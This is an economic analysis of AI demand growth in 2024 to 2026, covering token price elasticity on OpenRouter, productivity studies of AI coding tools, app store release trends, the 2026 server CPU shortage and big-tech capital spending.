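These measured elasticities look far too small to explain the growth of AI use. In the 32 months to October 2026, OpenRouter's traffic grew about 13,700-fold while the quality-adjusted price fell about 25-fold. Price alone could explain that growth only if the elasticity were about 3.

The table shows the effect that a 25-fold fall in price alone would have at different elasticities, and how much growth would be left for other causes to explain.

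| Elasticity | Growth in tokens from price alone | Change in spending from price alone | Growth left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 5 | × 0.20 | × 2,700 |
| 0.69 | × 9 | × 0.37 | × 1,500 |
| 1.11 | × 36 | × 1.4 | × 380 |
| 2 | × 625 | × 25 | × 22 |

The measured figures of 0.69 and 1.11 are for single versions and hosts, so the market's short-run elasticity is probably nearer the top of the table. At that elasticity, if only the price had changed, customers would have bought several times as many tokens but spent less in total.

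The estimated elasticity depends heavily on which price is used. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, or about 39 percent over the period. Explaining the growth with that price would require an elasticity of about 19, which is implausibly high. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell a thousandfold in two years. If that decline had continued for the whole 32 months, an elasticity of about one would explain the growth. But most customers in 2026 were not buying the cheapest model that matched GPT-4. The 25-fold figure is the most reasonable of the three because it follows the models people used and adjusts for differences in those models' capabilities.

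Some of the remaining growth is specific to OpenRouter. Its revenue from paid models grew between tenfold and thirtyfold a year, while OpenAI's total revenue roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's grew about 4.5-fold. The smallest gap between these rates, tenfold against 4.5-fold, would account for about eightfold growth if it had lasted for the whole period. But Zhang and colleagues note that OpenRouter's traffic grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products. Token use therefore grew rapidly elsewhere too, even if OpenRouter's share of paid business increased.

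Better models are another likely cause, but their effect is hard to see in the traffic records. In 2025 total traffic on OpenRouter did not jump after most major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new model took almost all its traffic from the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The clearest exceptions were cheap models. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, growth in total traffic closely followed the model's use, and total traffic rose unusually fast after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. This suggests that low prices bring in new work, although both models were also fast, and other events may have coincided with their release.

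New uses probably account for much of the rest. By 2026, coding agents and general-purpose agents dominated the largest applications on OpenRouter, and an agent uses far more tokens per job than a chatbot. But lower prices also lead to new uses. A company may build an agent that reads every incoming invoice only because tokens have become cheap. The long-run elasticity includes such uses, but an estimate based on daily prices, or on the 16 weeks after a price change, misses most of them. The long-run elasticity could therefore be well above the short-run figures, though it would reach 3 only if lower prices had caused all the growth.

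Measuring the long-run elasticity would require comparing similar customers who faced different prices for several years. OpenRouter's records don't allow this comparison because AI prices have fallen for everyone at once. The records also leave out large companies that negotiate their own prices. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies to switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who chose a service designed to make switching easy. A large company's total use of AI could still respond strongly to price, because a small saving on each task can justify automating a process that runs millions of times.

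## How much more software is written, released and used

Between 2024 and 2026, customers bought far more tokens than falling prices alone seem to explain, and coding agents used many of them. Whether customers keep buying depends partly on what those tokens produce. A company that gets useful programs has a reason to keep paying, and each program that people use needs some computing to run. Code that nobody finishes or uses takes as many accelerators to write, but it needs no computing afterwards, and the customer may eventually decide it was a waste of money.

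### Trials of coding tools

The first popular AI coding tools offered autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, launched its Copilot autocomplete in June 2022. GitHub's researchers asked 95 developers to write a small web server, and those with Copilot finished about 55 percent faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, this became the field's most repeated productivity figure, although it came from a single two-hour exercise.

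Gains were smaller in trials inside companies. Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, and those with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests (proposals to add finished changes to a project) by 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft but by only about 8 percent at Accenture.

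The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on large public projects they already worked on, as reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

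That trial used the tools of early 2025, and its result is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work on which AI helps most. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

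Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Even those figures may be too high, since developers in the first trial had badly misjudged their own speed. METR separately analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that the agent made tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster, which it regards as a rough upper limit on the true gain.

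AI can speed up work by more than it increases the value produced, because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken a long time to build by hand, but it isn't very important to the project. Epoch AI makes the same point about the code of OpenAI's Codex. Some of that code would not have been worth writing without AI, so counting all the hours it would have taken exaggerates the gain.

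These extra tasks make productivity harder to measure, but they are also evidence that demand responds to price. The researcher wanted the dashboard only at the new price, and writing it used tokens even though it was worth little. Because its value was low, the researcher might stop ordering dashboards if tokens became more expensive.

Such studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used five of them. A study that follows the same developers from their first lines of code to the finished program avoids part of this problem.

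### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. (Demirer also led the study of hosts' prices on OpenRouter.) Developers on GitHub save their work in commits, each a set of related changes. They then open a pull request to ask other developers to review and accept the changes. A repository holds all the code for one project, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users.

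The researchers compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work on a task unsupervised and submit the result as a pull request. To determine when each developer started using a tool, they used Copilot's internal records, which Microsoft supplied, and traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads an instruction file with a special name, so a developer who adds that file to a project is almost certainly using Claude Code.

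The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They needed this comparison group because people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so comparing only their own output before and after adoption would be misleading. They chose the previous year because, by 2025, many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately, and the real non-users may have been less active developers to begin with.

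They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's earlier average. If an adopter went from 10 commits a week to 22 while the matched developer went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be 110 percent. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimentation had passed. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
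|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | +30% |

Developers who used all three kinds of tool made about 180 percent more commits, worked on about 50 percent more projects and put out about 30 percent more releases. These totals assume that the effects of each tool can be added together, although the people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 were different from those who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents add nothing to the total for releases because they cannot publish releases themselves.

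The effect on commits is probably real. To check that they weren't just measuring bursts of enthusiasm, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect, and Docker, which packages programs to run on any machine, raised commits by 23 percent. The autocomplete estimate of 36 percent is also fairly close to the 26 percent from the company trials, which Demirer and Musolff helped run. Among early Claude Code users, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the effects in late 2026 may be larger.

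However, these averages overstate the growth in total code because they give every developer equal weight, and the least active developers gained most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent in the most active. Weighting each group by how much it wrote before gives an increase of about 70 percent, compared with the average of 109 percent.

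The figure for releases could be too high or too low. For each developer, the researchers counted how many of the projects that person had recently worked on published a release in a given week. Someone who starts contributing to more projects therefore gets credit for more releases, even if no project releases more often. But the calculation leaves out the majority of developers, who had no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, so it misses people who released their first program with the help of AI. The study also excludes tools such as Replit and Lovable, which serve mainly non-programmers, so it would not count the plumber's invoicing tool.

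Results also varied by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code had 29 percent more releases, but the estimated effect was close to zero for Codex and GitHub's interactive agent.

### Why releases grow less than code

Someone has to check that new lines of code work together, decide which changes belong in the program, review the pull request and prepare the release. If the amount of code triples and the time for these jobs stays the same, much of the extra code never reaches users. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort doesn't change, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

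[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when it receives one percent more from the stage before, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and human effort. The values *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best and make *ρ* equal to −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting this into the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, close to the observed 1.51. Repeating the calculation for the four remaining stages gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with 1.10 in the data.

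An elasticity as low as 0.25 means that extra code is a poor replacement for human review. Under the formula, even unlimited code would produce only 59 percent more files and 9.5 percent more releases. Tripling the code already achieved almost all of that increase, so a tool that only wrote code faster would have added very little.

Interactive agents have already exceeded this limit, with 20 percent more releases, because they also help with later work, such as summarizing changes for human reviewers. The model predicts much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than interactive agents achieved, which suggests human review limits output less as AI takes over more of the stages.

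The elasticity of 0.25 is therefore a poor guide to agents, because it comes entirely from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022. The fall in computing spending it implied for the software company in the earlier example may not happen with agents.

The model also holds human effort fixed at every stage, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and treat the elasticity as suggestive. Part of the early drop may also arise because agents tend to write longer code for the same job, but that cannot explain the drop from pull requests to releases.

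How much reviewing agents can take over depends on what the reviewer needs to know. Demirer, who teaches at the business school MIT Sloan, told the school that AI can relieve bottlenecks in processes that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A lot of reviewing does depend on such knowledge. For example, someone checking a change to a company's payroll program may need to know about a union agreement that isn't recorded in the code.

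Slow review first limits the hardware demand from running software, because a program that is never released needs no server. Demand from writing software can keep growing for a while, because agents use tokens on every attempt, including those that reviewers reject. But a company whose reviewers are fully occupied has little reason to pay for more code, so slow review could eventually limit that demand too.

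### New code and new apps

Output has grown across GitHub as well as among individual developers. The number of pull requests accepted and public repositories created each month rose steadily from 2019 to 2024, then accelerated in early 2025. Pull requests accelerated more than repositories, as expected from the study of individual developers. About 4 percent of GitHub commits carried Claude Code's signature by February 2026, according to METR, and Demirer and colleagues put its share of public commits above 5 percent in early 2026. These figures understate the use of agents, because they cover only one agent and developers often commit its work under their own names.

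A new repository may be an abandoned experiment, so app stores give a better count of software that somebody wanted to publish. The main estimates come from the market research firms Sensor Tower and Appfigures.

| Estimate | Stores | Period | New apps | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures | Apple | 2025 | 557,000 | +24% |
| Sensor Tower | Apple | 2025 | nearly 600,000 | +30% |
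| Appfigures | Apple and Google | First quarter of 2026 | not given | +60% |
| Appfigures | Apple | First quarter of 2026 | not given | +80% |
| Sensor Tower | Apple | First quarter of 2026 | 235,800 | +84% |
| Sensor Tower | Apple | First half of 2026 | about 560,000 | about +100% |

The two most quoted figures for growth in app releases in the first quarter of 2026 are 84 percent, from Sensor Tower (Tilley, *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, 2026), and 60 percent, from Appfigures. They differ mainly because Appfigures included Google Play, where growth was slower. For Apple's App Store alone, Appfigures found 80 percent growth, according to Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026). The firms' figures for 2025 also differ slightly, perhaps because Appfigures published *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) in early December, before the year ended.

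The increase followed a long decline. Sensor Tower estimates that annual App Store releases fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024, which implies nearly 900,000 releases in 2016, a level programmers reached without AI. The 2025 total was still about a third below that. At the pace of the first half of 2026, the year would end with about 1.1 million new apps, more than in 2016.

App downloads have grown much more slowly. App Store downloads rose by just 2 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Sensor Tower data cited in Mendes (2026), *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*.

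Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces and, in three of them, measured how much use each month's new programs got in their first three months. They excluded large companies such as Apple and Google, whose programs often come installed on new devices.

Apple's App Store had 30,000 to 50,000 new releases a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google Play's releases had fallen for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 a month by mid-2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed little change.

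Total use of the new programs did not rise in any of the three marketplaces with usage data. It was roughly flat on Apple's and Google's stores between 2024 and 2025 and continued to decline on Chrome's. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps that found at least a small audience, measured as 10 or more ratings after three months, fell from 21 to 14 percent. Releases therefore had to rise by half just to keep the number of such apps the same. The share of Chrome extensions with at least 10 downloads fell from 82 to 69 percent over the same year.

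Demirer and colleagues give two possible explanations. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish an app but not to test it, polish it or find out what users want. Or the apps may be good but hard to find, since more of them compete for the same search results and recommendations.

The study cannot show which explanation is right. MacStories, an app review site, reports in *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) that developers have sent it far more apps since late 2025 and that the share of good ones has barely changed. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because developers who write to reviewers probably care more about their apps than those who don't.

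If the new apps are good but hard to find, their use and the demand for servers could still grow as people discover them. If the apps are poor, that growth won't come until developers make better ones. In both cases, time spent on new apps often replaces time spent on old ones.

The measures also miss some kinds of use. Apple doesn't publish download numbers, so the researchers relied on ratings, and an app that 50 people use every day may have no ratings. They followed only new apps, but developers also use AI to improve existing ones, which have most of the users. Three months is also a short time for a new app to find an audience. Still, Sensor Tower's 2 percent covers downloads of both old and new apps, so there is no sign so far of a large increase in consumer demand for apps.

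### Software made inside companies

The biggest gap in this evidence is software that companies make for their own use. It appears in no app store, and most companies keep its code private. Demirer and colleagues name it as an important part of the market that their study doesn't cover.

One of their checks suggests how large the gap might be. Judging by GitHub's internal records for November 2025, they could identify only 24 percent of all users of its autonomous agent from public code. The other 76 percent presumably used the agent only in private repositories, where companies do most of their work.

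Use is probably growing faster for internal software than in the app stores, because the two explanations for unused apps, slow discovery and poor quality, apply less to it. A company that orders a tool for its warehouse already has people waiting to use it, so the tool doesn't have to compete with 100,000 other new apps that month. The tool can also be plain and a little awkward if it saves the staff time.

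Human review may be a greater obstacle, because mistakes in a company's important systems are costly. At large companies, every new tool also has to work with old systems that few employees fully understand.

The available evidence shows that companies use AI to write code, but gives little indication of how much software results. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, surveyed 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies and found that 93 percent used AI coding tools at least once a month, according to Dubach. The trials of Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture found that developers completed more tasks, but they tested autocomplete and did not track whether the software was used. *One Developer Is All You Need* is a 2026 case study of a single AI-assisted developer working on a large company's existing software. That kind of software is relevant here, but a study of one developer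 cannot show how much companies are producing overall.

Cloud providers could measure this better by counting the new programs their customers start each month and the processor time each one uses. When they discuss cloud sales with investors, they do not separate new programs from old ones.

Small internal tools would need little hardware other than memory, even in very large numbers. A million programs like the plumber's would together keep only about 16 processor cores busy. Writing them, at 7 million tokens each, would take 7 trillion tokens, or about 4 percent of a week's traffic on OpenRouter in October 2026. Internal software would need much more hardware if the programs called AI models every time they ran, or if companies had agents constantly testing and changing them.

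## The computing that coding agents use, and the shortage of server processors

Writing a program takes computing even if nobody uses the result. In spring 2026, researchers had coding agents translate a proof from the theory of quantum computing into code that a machine can check. Few people will ever run that code, but the agents used more than 22 billion tokens on it, according to *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026). That would have been enough to build about 3,000 invoicing tools like the plumber's, at 7 million tokens each.

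### What each step uses

Suppose the plumber asks an agent to add a late fee to unpaid invoices. The agent's work alternates between two sets of hardware.

| Step | Accelerator and HBM | Server CPU, DRAM and storage |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Process the text of the files and add it to the KV cache | Search the project and load files from storage |
| Plan | Produce a plan, token by token | Almost nothing |
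| Write | Produce the new code, token by token | Save the changed files |
| Run tests | Nothing for this user | Start the program and a test database, create sample invoices |
| Read the errors | Process the error messages | Collect the output and send it to the model |

If the test shows the program charging a late fee to someone who has already paid, the agent edits the code and runs the test again. It may do this dozens of times.

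The model and the sandbox also use memory while each waits for the other. The model's KV cache stays in place during a test, and the sandbox keeps its DRAM while the model writes.

The number of attempts and the length of each depend heavily on the model. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested agents on jobs whose requirements changed twice. Grok 4.6, from xAI, and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had almost the same success rate, 67.9 and 67.2 percent. But GLM used about seven times as many tokens per successful job, including the tokens it used on failures. Companies that switched to a more efficient model could therefore write the same amount of software with far fewer tokens.

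### Larger requests, and many more of them

So far the trend has gone the other way. Zhang and colleagues found that the average request coding agents sent to a model through OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. The quality-adjusted price of tokens fell over the same months, but that may not be why requests grew. When they compared models with different prices, the link between price and tokens per request was slightly negative or slightly positive, depending on the method.

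Programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use. A second classification gives a lower figure because it counts agent tasks, such as carrying out a workflow, separately. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding made up 33 percent of tokens in a sample of requests from June to October 2026, and agent tasks another 33 percent. Some of those agent tasks probably involve code too. Coding requests in the sample averaged 61,000 tokens and agent requests 48,000, compared with about 9,500 for everything else.

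Borri and colleagues also counted the tokens in responses that end with the model calling a tool, a good sign that an agent is at work. The count grew from 1.8 trillion in September 2025 to 371 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026. These tokens rose from 8.5 to 76.8 percent of all OpenRouter tokens and made up 80 percent of the year's growth in traffic. The researchers estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's tokens, so other services may have changed less.

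Cached tokens need little arithmetic. They made up 90.7 percent of the input in the quantum-proof project, close to the share in the Copilot records. If 93 percent of the tokens in the average OpenRouter request were cached, the accelerator processed about 3,000 new tokens per request in March and 8,000 in October. If requests grew mainly because conversations got longer, the cached share rose, and new tokens increased by less than that.

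But longer conversations need larger caches, so token counts are a better guide to demand for memory than to demand for arithmetic.

### How many CPUs an accelerator needs

In April 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told investors that data centers had gone from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four. He said agents could bring the ratio to one to one, or even to more CPUs than GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying*, 2026). A data center with 100,000 GPUs needs 12,500 CPUs at one for every eight, 25,000 at one for every four and 100,000 at one to one.

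Intel and AMD both sell CPUs. AMD's brochure *Why Is Everyone Talking About CPUs and Agentic AI?* attributes 50 to 90 percent of an agent's running time to the CPU, citing an early version of the study by Raj and colleagues. In the current version, an agent that searches a large document collection fits that range, at 81 to 89 percent, but tools took as little as 25 percent of a coding agent's time and about 12 percent of a math agent's.

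The number of server CPUs that agents need depends heavily on the share of their time spent running tools. For a rough estimate, suppose that an accelerator handles 100 model calls at once, each running tool keeps one CPU core busy, and a server CPU has 64 cores. If tools take 5 percent of an agent's time and the model takes 85 percent, about six tools are running for every 100 model calls.

| Measurement | Time in tools | Time in the model | Cores busy per accelerator | CPUs needed |
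|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot records | 5% | 85% | 6 | 1 per 11 accelerators |
| Laboratory, slower GPU, lower result | 25% | 75% | 33 | 1 per 2 |
| Laboratory, slower GPU, higher result | 38% | 62% | 61 | 1 per 1 |
| Laboratory, faster GPU | 65% | 35% | 186 | 3 per 1 |

The laboratory rows assume that any time not spent running tools was spent running the model. The Copilot figures are the better guide to everyday coding, and they suggest that the old ratio of one to eight would be enough.

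Memory could increase the number of servers needed. With the Copilot shares, 100 simultaneous model calls mean about 118 active sessions. If each session's sandbox reserves 4 gigabytes of DRAM, the sandboxes need about 470 gigabytes, nearly all the memory in one of the laboratory's servers. The operator would then need about one server per accelerator, even though more than nine-tenths of the cores would be idle. Operators can avoid some of this memory use by moving idle sandboxes to storage, and many coding agents run their tools on the programmer's own computer.

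Operators have a strong reason to buy enough CPUs, because an overloaded CPU delays the next request to the model and leaves an expensive accelerator underused. When Raj and colleagues doubled the number of coding tasks running at once from 64 to 128, on machines with 64 and 72 CPU cores, the average tool call took 53 to 94 percent longer, but the average model call took only 6 to 18 percent longer. Better scheduling can help. The researchers got up to 1.7 times as much work from the same machine, running an agent that searches the web, by limiting how many tasks ran at once.

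The right ratio of CPUs to GPUs is still unsettled. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (November 2026) describes the way agents combine the two as "not well characterized" by current tests.

### A change in the ratio causes a temporary surge

A higher ratio of CPUs to accelerators raises CPU orders most while operators are adding CPUs to their existing fleets. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, with one CPU for every eight, and adds 50,000 accelerators a year. It normally buys 6,250 CPUs a year. If it moves the whole fleet to one CPU for every four within a year, it needs 37,500 CPUs and has to buy 25,000, four times the usual number. The year after, it buys 12,500, half as many, even though it is adding accelerators as fast as before.

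The effect on the whole CPU market is smaller, because most server CPUs run ordinary programs. If one new CPU in ten is installed alongside accelerators, a move from one CPU per eight accelerators to one per four raises total CPU demand by 10 percent, and a move to one CPU per accelerator raises it by 70 percent. But chipmakers can't add much capacity within a few months, so even a 10 percent increase can cause a shortage.

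Higher prices do little to reduce these CPU orders. If a CPU costs a quarter as much as an accelerator and there is one CPU for every four accelerators, a 40 percent rise in CPU prices adds only about 2 percent to the combined cost of the chips. A company that would otherwise leave accelerators idle will pay the increase. This fits the Hicks–Marshall rule that demand for an input responds little to its price when the input is a small part of total cost and has no good substitute.

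### The shortage of 2026

Server CPUs had been easier to get than accelerators or memory. But in February 2026 Intel warned Chinese customers that they might wait up to six months for some models, and AMD's waits reached eight to ten weeks, according to RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs* (2026). Prices of Intel's server products in China had generally risen by more than 10 percent.

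By late April, waits of around six months had become more widespread, and server CPU prices had risen 10 to 20 percent since March. Zinsner told investors that the value of Intel's unfilled orders "starts with a B". He didn't give the exact amount or the period it covered, but even $1 billion would be about a fifth of the $5.1 billion in revenue that Intel's data center and AI business earned that quarter. Some customers may have ordered more than they needed in the hope of getting enough.

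In July some CPU prices in China were more than 40 percent higher than in January and still rising by over 10 percent a month, according to an unnamed source in AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026). Customers were signing contracts that typically guaranteed a quantity for about a year but didn't fix the price. Buyers who accept such terms are more worried about going without CPUs than about overpaying.

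### Agents and the other causes

The shortage of server processors is the most direct link between coding agents and a scarce component, but agents did not start it. Zinsner acknowledged in October 2025 that Intel's older production lines could not supply both the server and PC markets. That month, responses that called a tool made up only 10 percent of OpenRouter's tokens.

The shortage was partly due to Intel's low manufacturing yields, the share of chips on each wafer that work. In February, waits were longest for Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips, and much longer than for AMD's chips. A general surge in demand alone would probably have affected the two companies more equally. AMD's problem was that it relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which was giving priority to AI chips.

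Early buying made the shortage worse. A server needs both CPUs and memory, so when memory prices began to rise in late 2025, Chinese customers brought forward their CPU purchases to lock in cheaper memory. Early purchases normally reduce later demand, but CPU prices were still climbing in July, so either other demand had taken over or customers kept buying early because memory was still getting more expensive.

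Sales in the third quarter of 2026 are better evidence that demand had grown. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's server sales to both cloud providers and other companies more than doubled from a year earlier. Intel also reported its fastest growth in data center revenue in 15 years, so AMD's growth can't be explained only by sales Intel lost to its production problems. Higher prices explain part of the growth, but if AMD's prices rose by 20 to 40 percent, doubled revenue still means it sold roughly 40 to 70 percent more processors of the same kind.

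Neither company has published how many CPUs agents use, so it is harder to say how much of this demand came from them. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud", but AMD also sold many CPUs to coordinate accelerators in AI developers' own systems. Some of those systems train models rather than run users' tools. Production problems and early buying probably explain much of the shortage at the start of 2026, while growing AI demand, including demand from agents, is the main reason it lasted.

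### Supply in late 2026

Intel was still short of server CPUs at the end of October. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave three reasons, according to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026). Intel's newer production process, Intel 3, still had problems with yields and manufacturing time, though both were improving. The whole industry lacked advanced organic substrates, the layered boards on which manufacturers mount chips. And an explosion at an Intel factory in Israel had killed two workers and shut the plant, which would reduce shipments of some older server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

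None of these constraints has to be permanent. Intel raised $20 billion from investors in August and is spending it on manufacturing capacity. It also expects PC chip sales to fall by 20 percent in the fourth quarter, because expensive memory has pushed up the price of PCs. The drop in sales could free some capacity for server chips, but only on production lines that can make both, and it won't increase the supply of substrates.

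AMD has gained from Intel's difficulties. AMD's share of server processors had reached 35.5 percent by November (Lilly, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*, 2026). The company told investors that its server CPU revenue could double in 2027 (Eastmoney, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会*, 2026). This forecast comes from the seller, and it depends on supply and on customers continuing to raise the ratio of CPUs to accelerators.

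An executive at an American company that builds Intel-based systems told Martin that he hadn't seen the CPU shortage. He thought that server makers such as Dell had set aside enough CPUs for ordinary business customers, while the largest cloud companies were trying to buy everything available. His customers were not yet building data centers for agents that need one CPU per GPU. If they start, a second wave of orders could arrive after the cloud companies have enough CPUs.

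### Does AI spending raise ordinary cloud use?

Amazon claims that its customers' AI spending also increases their use of ordinary computing, storage and networking. Fitzgerald quotes its chief executive, Andy Jassy, telling investors in October 2026 that there was a "corresponding increase in core consumption". Jassy expected the link to strengthen as customers put more AI systems into everyday use.

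Jassy gave no figures to support this claim, and Amazon has an interest in making it. The company was spending more than its operations brought in that quarter, and additional sales of ordinary services would help justify the spending. Those sales would also give it an advantage over newer cloud companies that mostly rent out accelerators.

The CPU shortage makes the claim more plausible, since cloud companies probably wouldn't compete for processors they couldn't use or rent out. AMD's brochure also cites the data company Databricks, which says its customers' agents now create 80 percent of the databases on its platform and 97 percent of the testing and development environments. But Databricks is also a vendor, and its figures don't measure how much computing the databases use. An agent may create a database for a test and delete it a minute later.

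Even if AI customers buy more ordinary computing, AI may not be the reason. A growing company may simply need more computing of every kind. A company may also move its existing programs to Amazon's servers to keep them close to the AI models it uses, which adds little to total demand.

Amazon could test the claim with its billing records by comparing customers that started using AI with similar customers that didn't. If the first group's ordinary computing grew from 100 to 130 units and the second group's from 100 to 120, AI would explain about 10 of the first group's 30 units of growth. The comparison should use hours of processor time, since revenue also rises with prices. It should also include the servers that customers own, so that work moved from those servers to Amazon isn't counted as growth.

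Amazon would also have to separate the sandboxes in which agents work from the finished programs that people use. Use of newly released apps has hardly grown, so the sandboxes may account for much of any increase in ordinary cloud sales. If so, those sales are not an independent source of demand that could support the build-out if AI spending slowed, because they would fall along with the use of agents.

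## What the build-out costs and what revenue would repay it

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent about $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. If their ordinary cloud sales partly depend on AI spending, the money to repay the build-out has to come mainly from customers who pay for AI or from businesses, such as advertising, that AI makes more profitable.

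### Spending, cash and commitments

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald collected these figures from the companies' earnings announcements, except for Microsoft's third-quarter spending, which comes from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). The expected total is almost three times what the four companies spent in 2024. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late, so the cut isn't a sign of weaker demand.

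The guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald, a blogger who also invests in start-ups, thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars.

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. The rest includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and AWS also buys ordinary servers for customers who don't use AI.

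The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, fell to $62.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, 70 percent less than a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet and Meta also spent more than they brought in during the third quarter, although Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion partly reflects a European fine and the cost of stocking TPU systems for sale.

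A profitable investment can produce negative free cash flow, because free cash flow counts the whole price of a server in the year of purchase. Suppose a company buys a server for $100 and earns $30 a year from it for six years, starting the year after, a return of about 20 percent a year. If the company buys one server in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, its cash flow is minus $100, then minus $170, then minus $310. Every server is profitable, but the shortfall grows for as long as purchases double each year.

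But a company in this position needs another source of money. Alphabet relies heavily on search advertising, which grew 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the first. After it announced these results, its shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled.

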